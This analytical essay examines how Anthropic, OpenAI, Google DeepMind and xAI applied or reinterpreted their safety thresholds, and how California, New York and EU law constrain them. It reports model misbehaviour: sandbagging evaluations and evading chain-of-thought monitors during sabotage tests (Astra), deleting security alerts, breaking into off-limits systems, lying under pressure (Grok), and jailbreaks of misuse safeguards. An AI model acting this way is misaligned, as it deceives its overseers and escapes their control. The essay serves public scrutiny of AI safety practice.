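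Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the due date, when readers could have expected it to say clearly whether it had met the goal. Stopping a check that finds nothing may still be sensible. Anthropic said it wanted to think more about which alignment goals are most effective. It kept only the promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days, in a looser form than the original. Since July, the 90 days have started when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new version, rather than when it changes the Constitution internally.

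Anthropic tends to finish goals that end in a document or a prototype. The goal it retired was the most open-ended and the only one about whether Claude itself behaves as intended. The roadmap on Anthropic's website, as updated on 19 October (Anthropic, 2026), has no dated alignment goal. Its five remaining goals are due between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027, and include automated investigation of cyberattacks and centralised records of all critical AI development inside the company.

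### The weapons threshold that moved

Version 3.0 contained a threshold for models that could "significantly help" expert teams develop new chemical or biological weapons, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic replaced it in May 2026. The new threshold is harder to reach in one respect, because a model has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would need, but easier in another, because the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

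Three months later, the company reported that its models may significantly help the relevant kind of attacker but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web. The old threshold also used the words "significantly help", but it required the weapons to be far more destructive than COVID-19, so the report doesn't prove that a model had crossed it. Still, Anthropic's finding now depends on the distinction between helping experts and replacing them, which the company introduced shortly before making the finding.

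If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic planned to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to send governments recommendations on detecting such weapons. Crossing it would not have required a pause, but the wider filters would have blocked more of the harmless requests that biologists and chemists make.

### How does Anthropic define AI-accelerated research?

The threshold that Anthropic eventually crossed concerns AI that speeds up the development of AI. Progress could then outrun the company's safety work, and every other danger in the policy could arrive sooner. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met by what the company calls "dramatic acceleration", for which three things must be true:

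- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- Automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

The doubling means as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so a lab that doubled its rate of progress would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year instead of ninefold.

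Anthropic has revised the definition repeatedly.

| Version | Definition of the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Split in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating overall progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could achieve in one year what took two years between 2018 and 2024 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The doubling refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
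| 3.4 (July 2026) | Not met if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed |

The April clarification made a large difference. Ajeya Cotra of METR explains why with a rough calculation. Progress depends on computing power as well as algorithms, and AI researchers cannot speed up the supply of computing power. She therefore estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work about four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the first figure. So a lab would double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled its rate of progress.

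The July revision also clarified that AI could double the rate of progress, compared with what it would have been, without meeting the threshold. For example, if progress would have halved without AI's help but AI kept it at its old speed, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because nothing would suggest that progress was about to accelerate sharply. The company said the threshold was meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. It admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

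Both changes reflect defensible readings of what Anthropic originally wanted to detect. In both cases, Anthropic chose the reading under which a lab would reach the threshold later. It made the July change a week before the date on which its next risk report would assess the models.

### Was the threshold crossed?

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had lost some of its best ways to measure this. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered gains in capability, because its models had become too good at them.

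Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate was slightly below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR read the private version. It had already reviewed the same part of the February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text (METR, 2026). This time it calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate. In the example above, a lab at that rate would improve about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold, and no existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two.

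METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR objected more strongly that the public report had understated the acceleration. The report described it as "less than two", which would not lead a reader to expect a figure as high as 1.97.

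On the same day, 5 November, METR published a wider study of the company. Most of the METR staff involved thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as AI development running at around twice the speed of a year earlier. The full result was less certain:

- A score that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8.
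- Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, with other causes playing a large role at first.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to speed up their own research. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. A company can fairly withhold a training method for commercial reasons, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgment about whether a safety threshold has been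 crossed.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. She had not worked on the study or seen the redacted material. She and the researchers who leaned the other way were also judging different dates. METR's review concerned July, while her conclusion rested on the twelve months to October.

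Anthropic announced its own conclusion in its prospectus, after changing its account of the threshold as it amended the filing:

- In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
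- On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and its forecasts for future models, not on anything its current models had shown.

A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

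Counting expectations makes the threshold a better warning, because benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research that caused it, and a lab that waited for them would act too late. It also makes the threshold harder to test, because nobody outside the company can dispute a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic could have kept calling the evidence unclear but chose not to. By November 2026 crossing the threshold no longer meant a long pause, so the finding fits Holden Karnofsky's view that labs assess risk more honestly when less depends on the answer. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid, since it is strictly liable for false statements in its prospectus.

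### What did crossing it require?

Under the policy in force in May 2025, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. Without that protection, Anthropic could not have continued training and deploying such models.

In the 2026 version, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security close to that level. Its own list for the threshold contains five measures, and it was already working on all of them by 10 November.

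| Measure | Position when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold |
|---|---|
| Moonshot security research | Two projects largely complete |
| Comprehensive records of AI development, with AI searching them for threats | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Systematic tests of Claude's alignment | Continuing, although the roadmap goal had been retired |
| Red-teaming that outperforms the bounty hunters | Completed in October |
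| Risk reports on all of this, with outside review | Next report due by February 2027 |

Anthropic words the list as things "we will" do, but according to a footnote it summarises plans made elsewhere and adds no new ones. The list sets no deadline for putting the measures in place once the threshold is met. In the roadmap, Anthropic had expected to finish most of them by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. The threshold was met sooner than that, before the record-keeping was finished.

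The firmest duty is outside review. At least one independent reviewer must examine an essentially unredacted risk report if the report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. Anthropic had found that the company as a whole met the threshold but its newest released model did not. If the next report covers only models like that one, Anthropic could argue that the policy doesn't require a review. Anthropic has used outside reviewers voluntarily. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, though The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not yet done so.

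Anthropic handles its legal duties separately, in its Frontier Compliance Framework. On its own policy, the company told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more.

### The delays of November 2026

Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On 30 November, its chief executive set out voluntary steps alongside his proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). The voluntary steps included delaying the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, the general release of new models, and their full deployment inside the company.

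Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Starting it later delays the next model itself and everything that depends on that model.

Delaying general release gives Anthropic more time to test a model and strengthen its safeguards before the public can misuse it. But the delay does little to stop the model from accelerating AI research, because staff can use it to build the next one before it is released. It could even widen the gap between what the lab can do and what the public can do.

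Delaying full internal deployment addresses that problem directly, because Anthropic's threshold concerns AI's contribution to the company's own research, and most of that contribution comes from models its staff use every day. This delay would also be the hardest for outsiders to see, since labs don't normally announce when their employees get a new model.

No written trigger appears to have required any of the three delays. The policy attaches no automatic delay to meeting the AI-research threshold. It would have required Anthropic to delay if the company had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors had contained the risk. Amodei did not present the delays as required on either ground, and he called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". The policy mentions pausing in other cases, but only as something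 Anthropic "would strongly consider".

Amodei went further than the company had suggested a month before. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. In February Anthropic had given up its promise to pause alone, and in November it delayed its own models although no promise required it to. On both occasions, its managers' judgement mattered more than the written rule.

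Because the delays are voluntary, Anthropic can end them without amending anything. Outsiders would need to know the original schedule to tell how long a delay lasted, or whether a model was late for some other reason. They may be able to learn this from the evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in the company, who have access similar to its employees', if Anthropic lets them publish what they find. Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but he gives no test or deadline for deciding this, and the company would be the only judge.

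## What did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do when their rules applied?

Anthropic often changed a rule shortly before it would have applied. In the cases below, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not change their rules, and most disputes were about what those rules required. OpenAI followed one of its rules with little dispute.

### OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks. It was the first product the company treated as "High" in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches that level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and, before releasing it, put safeguards against misuse in place.

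OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent had crossed this threshold, but it added the safeguards as a precaution. They included two-stage automated monitoring, in which a fast classifier picked out content about biology and a second model examined it more closely and could block it.

The rule worked because OpenAI chose to apply it to a doubtful case. If the company had released the product without the safeguards, critics would have found it very hard to prove a breach. They would have had to show that the model gave novices "meaningful" help, which the rule did not quantify. OpenAI also had the safeguards ready, so it could follow the rule and still release the product.

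### Was the rule for GPT-5.3-Codex ambiguous?

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again applied the classification without being certain that the model qualified. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. In one, it completed 80% of attacks on simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

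At this level, the framework requires safeguards against people misusing the model and against misalignment, meaning that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. A model that is good at hacking could be dangerous inside OpenAI if it used that skill to escape the company's controls. The rule requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment".

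OpenAI applied the safeguards against misuse but said its rule on misalignment did not cover GPT-5.3-Codex. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the rule's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model has that autonomy if it can carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

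The quoted phrase does appear in the framework, but only in one of the three relevant columns.

| Column | Content for High cybersecurity capability | Mentions long-range autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations | No |
| Associated risk | More cyberattacks; with autonomy, a model could also get round OpenAI's own controls | Yes |
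| Safeguards | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, among others | No |

The framework's text favours the critics, although OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a company doesn't need a safeguard against a risk that cannot arise. The appendix, which is only illustrative, lists a lack of autonomy as one of five claims that a company could use to *meet* the requirement. It suggests evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously" as suitable evidence. It therefore treats the lack of autonomy as something for OpenAI to demonstrate.

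OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests tasks on a computer's command line. OpenAI told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, had confirmed the result.

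The other evidence was mixed. Testers from a US government centre saw the model make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts and then finished the attack. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test by the security firm Irregular.

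OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High cybersecurity capability, so it assumed that it did. It also lacked a reliable test for autonomy, but assumed the model fell short of that threshold. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it said this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

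The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore violating California's SB 53, which OpenAI denied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The critics' reading predates the release. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the new text, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

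OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by publishing its clarification before the release. If it had published a test of autonomy with a pass mark, outsiders could have checked its conclusion even if they accepted its reading of the framework. Failing that, an independent judge could have decided what the text meant. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether a model is covered, but OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and can make decisions without it.

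The safeguards against misuse caused less argument, although outsiders would have struggled to check those too. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI hired testers to attack its monitoring system, and in 1,375 hours they found six universal jailbreaks, which worked on all six sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. It succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI concluded that its testers' jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release and that its safeguards were sufficient, since it could also detect and ban users who broke through. That may be right, but the framework doesn't specify a jailbreak rate that would make safeguards insufficient.

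OpenAI promised to make the framework clearer in a future version. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it said it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Did OpenAI stop when a model became "Critical"?

The Preparedness Framework has a much firmer rule for a higher level, called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards that this level requires.

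After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that "it looks awfully like" the model involved had met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. If they were right, OpenAI should have halted development until it had the standards.

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused certain training for two weeks after the attack to strengthen its systems, then continued on a smaller scale. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) linked that longer pause to the framework's rewrite as well as the new safeguards.

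On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. OpenAI says Astra, a newer model, played no part in the attack. In the same announcement it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development while it worked on those safeguards, but it had already restarted the large training run by the time it announced the finding, so the announcement didn't trigger a new halt.

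OpenAI could argue that it had prepared for the threshold in advance, as a safety framework should encourage. Critics could reply that OpenAI decides when a model officially becomes Critical, so it can delay that decision until the safeguards are ready. To choose between these accounts, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI's tests first pointed to Critical capability, what training it did after that date, and when it wrote the required standards. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached this level, but on 1 September it was still linking to its April 2025 update.

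OpenAI published encouraging results for Astra. The model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not say in its announcement what score would have led it to withhold Astra.

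### The missing loss-of-control ratings

The dispute over Astra that followed concerned a second framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 and wrote to satisfy the laws of California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three risk tiers for each except manipulation. The tiers for loss of control depend on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive the people supervising it.

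OpenAI says in this framework that it estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. It promises to "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" when it launches a model.

On 14 September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to do this for three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards had no sections for the four risks and did not mention the tiers. OpenAI had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

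OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law, and said it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted specific legal requirements. It did not say which tier Astra was in.

The wording commits OpenAI to less than the allegation suggests. OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments, and some of what it released about Astra arguably fits that description. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra's actions raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

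The same overview contains less reassuring evidence. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before they answer. Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection when testers told it to, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage they had requested. A model is in the second tier if it can "reliably evade detection" in a variety of tests, including by evading chain-of-thought monitoring, and if its work is broadly equal to a human expert's. OpenAI had published evidence that bears directly on the rating without publishing the rating.

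One line in the system card giving Astra's tier and the reasons for it would have settled the matter. The framework also says OpenAI records its assessments in a separate model report, which a regulator could request to see whether it includes a tier. OpenAI can drop the tiers by amending the framework, and it has up to 30 days afterwards to publish the change. Outsiders might then spend a month holding the company to a rule it had already replaced.

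Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes a company statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", a problem closely related to loss of control. This is good evidence that OpenAI will withhold a model over safety. But OpenAI didn't specify that bar in its statement, so outsiders can't use the statement to predict what the company will do with the next model.

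### Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's framework requires new evaluations when an update gives a model "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The rule is meant to stop a company from testing a model once and then improving it substantially under the same name.

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. An earlier version of Deep Think had scored 45.1%, and most readers would call that rise material. The standard Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, but that comparison is less fair because part of the gap comes from Deep Think being a slower, more expensive mode.

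Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that the group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said the company had also carried out "additional safety evaluations", which had confirmed that it could safely release the model.

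A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the new Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. She argues that people seem to have spent that week using an unannounced model while Google cited tests of the previous model.

Google's two statements can both be true, and the second may mean that it kept its promise. The words Gallagher quotes require Google to evaluate an updated model, but not to publish the results. A higher score on abstract puzzles also doesn't show that a model has become better at helping with weapons or cyberattacks, but the rule requires new tests when performance rises because nobody can tell in advance which dangerous abilities have also risen.

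Google could have ended the argument by naming the model behind Deep Think and publishing the dates and subjects of the additional tests, even without the detailed results. If the framework had defined "material" with a number, such as a rise of ten percentage points on any of five named tests, nobody would have needed Google's interpretation to tell whether the rule applied.

### xAI's limit on lying

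xAI's framework of August 2025 had a number. To limit the risk of losing control of its models, the company made it a condition of deployment that a model keep "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK uses 1,000 questions to measure how often a model lies under pressure, according to LLM Stats' *MASK*. To learn what the model believes, testers first ask it neutrally. They then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, and compare the two answers.

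Suppose a model, asked plainly, correctly says that a manufacturer has recalled a heater. The testers then tell it to reply to a worried customer as the manufacturer's press officer. If it denies the recall, it has lied. A model that had never heard of the recall and gave the same reply would be mistaken but not dishonest, because its statement would match its belief. MASK therefore measures something different from accuracy, and a model could become more knowledgeable without becoming more honest.

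A week after publishing the limit, which requires a dishonesty rate below 50%, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI defended the release by saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

The rule refers to "system deployment" in general, with no exception for coding models. xAI could reasonably argue that MASK is a poor test of a coding tool, because programmers have little use for a model that answers as a press officer. But Gallagher points out that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models, because they often act on their own. A coding model that lies about whether it ran a test or deleted a file could do real damage. xAI could have avoided the dispute by listing the exempt models in August and setting a different limit for them.

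xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a rate of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, which would put the model just over the limit, but LLM Stats gives the model an honesty score of 51%, so the 49% must be the share of lies. The model met the rule by about ten questions in 1,000, a margin small enough to be due to chance.

Because xAI's limit was a public number, outsiders could see what they couldn't in the other cases: that one model was over the limit and another just under it. They didn't need to know anything about xAI's internal discussions. They could also tell that the whole argument about Grok Code Fast 1 depended on the claimed exemption, and they could debate whether the limit was sensible.

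Within weeks, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model that tells the truth in a role-play could still sabotage its developer's work, and a model that too willingly plays a dishonest press officer may never try to escape human control. xAI had not replied when the writer republished the post a week later.

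The 50% limit is also hard to defend. A model could lie in 499 cases out of 1,000 and still pass. MASK is designed to put models under pressure, so a score of 49% doesn't mean that a model lies half the time in ordinary use. But the limit would make more sense if xAI had explained why it chose 50%. The company said only that it planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

xAI has since rewritten its framework. The December 2025 version, xAI (2025), quotes a definition of catastrophic risk that includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) lists a tendency to deceive users among the behaviours it evaluates and tries to reduce.

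### What gave way in each case

| Case | What gave way | How it gave way |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Nothing | OpenAI treated a doubtful case as if the model had crossed the threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The trigger's wording | OpenAI read in a second condition, autonomy |
| Astra and the Critical level | Possibly the trigger's timing | OpenAI chose when to declare that the model had reached the threshold |
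| Astra and loss of control | Publication of evidence | OpenAI published related test results but no tier |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | The trigger's wording and publication of evidence | Google did not define "material" and gave no details of its extra tests |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | The rule's scope | xAI exempted coding models after setting a general limit |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | The level of the threshold | The limit allowed a model that lied in 49% of cases |

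Most of these gaps would have been easy to close. Without any better science, OpenAI could have stated Astra's tier, Google could have named the model behind Deep Think, and xAI could have written down an exemption before using it. Two of the problems are harder. OpenAI needs a reliable test of autonomy before it can set a meaningful pass mark, and nobody yet knows what score on an honesty test, if any, would show that a model is safe to deploy.

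## What changes when a law requires labs to follow their published rules?

A lab that interprets a voluntary framework in its own favour risks little more than criticism. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act add the threat of fines. All three require the largest labs to put their safety rules in writing, but let them decide most of what those rules contain.

### What must a lab publish in California?

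SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evades human control.

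The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. None of the ten requires a number. A company could plausibly cover outside assessment by writing that it consults experts when it thinks this would help.

Legislators had considered a stricter draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), that would have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, hire an independent auditor every year. The final law has neither requirement, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch" in its analysis.

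SB 53 is much more exact about reporting. By the day a company deploys a new model, it must publish a report on the model that includes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came 22 days after release, would have missed that deadline. Google called the release "experimental", and SB 53 exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption would be hard to claim for a product anyone could use. Companies also have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

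A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exception covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a company that breaks its own framework.

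### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how closely it follows California's law. The amendments therefore made the law's demands clearer without requiring labs to be much more exact.

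Labs in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, but legislators dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, so the department may be able to ask for more detail without a new statute.

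Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a lab's main duties don't depend on what it has promised. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

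The Code's signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers. They also agree to base "go/no-go decisions" on whether they consider systemic risks acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary in a comparison of the Code with labs' own policies. Each company still sets its own standard for "acceptable". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model text based mainly on the Code, combines sample wording with placeholder sections.

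| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a lab publish? | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk; the Commission gets fuller versions |
| How exact must it be? | It describes the lab's "approach" to ten subjects | Similar, though the regulator can add rules | Risk tiers must be measurable, but the lab chooses them |
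| How can the lab change it? | At any time, with reasons published within 30 days | As in California | At any time, with a changelog; the Commission gets the new text within five business days |
| Who checks? | The attorney general can sue; no routine audits | Department of Financial Services; no required audits | The Commission's AI Office, plus outside evaluators in some cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, though the governor's office described up to $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
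| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports the $1 million cap for New York. None of the three regimes requires a lab to give notice before weakening its framework.

### Why would a lab publish less?

If a company must by law follow the rules it publishes, each precise commitment is another way it could break the law. The effect on Northlake, the invented lab, depends on the size of the fine.

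In the earlier example, Northlake would break its exact promise rather than accept a $300 million delay. Outsiders had a 50% chance of proving that breach but only a 5% chance of proving a breach of the vague promise, so the vague promise was worth slightly more to the company. Now suppose a proven breach also brings a legal fine. In the EU column, Northlake has revenue of $30 billion, so the maximum fine is $900 million, and the Commission treats a broken promise as a breach of the AI Act.

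| | No fine | $1 million fine | $900 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Northlake keep the exact promise? | No | No | Yes |
| Expected value of the exact promise | $25m | $24.95m | $10m |
| Expected value of the vague promise | $28.5m | $28.5m | $24m |
| Gain from choosing the vague one | $3.5m | $3.5m | $14m |

A fine the size of California's changes almost nothing. The larger fine would make Northlake keep an exact promise, but also much less willing to publish one. A legislature that raises the penalty without setting a minimum for what the rules must cover could therefore lead labs to make fewer promises, even if they keep them more reliably.

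The calculation leaves out some effects of a small fine. A finding that a lab broke the law could damage its reputation, and lawyers could use the finding in other cases. Labs also can't avoid fines by publishing nothing, because California can fine a company for failing to publish a compliant framework.

### Anthropic's two documents

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (19 December 2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to say how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, although it could have named its Responsible Scaling Policy, then at version 2.2, as its legal framework.

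| | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and AI research; cyberattacks under study | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control |
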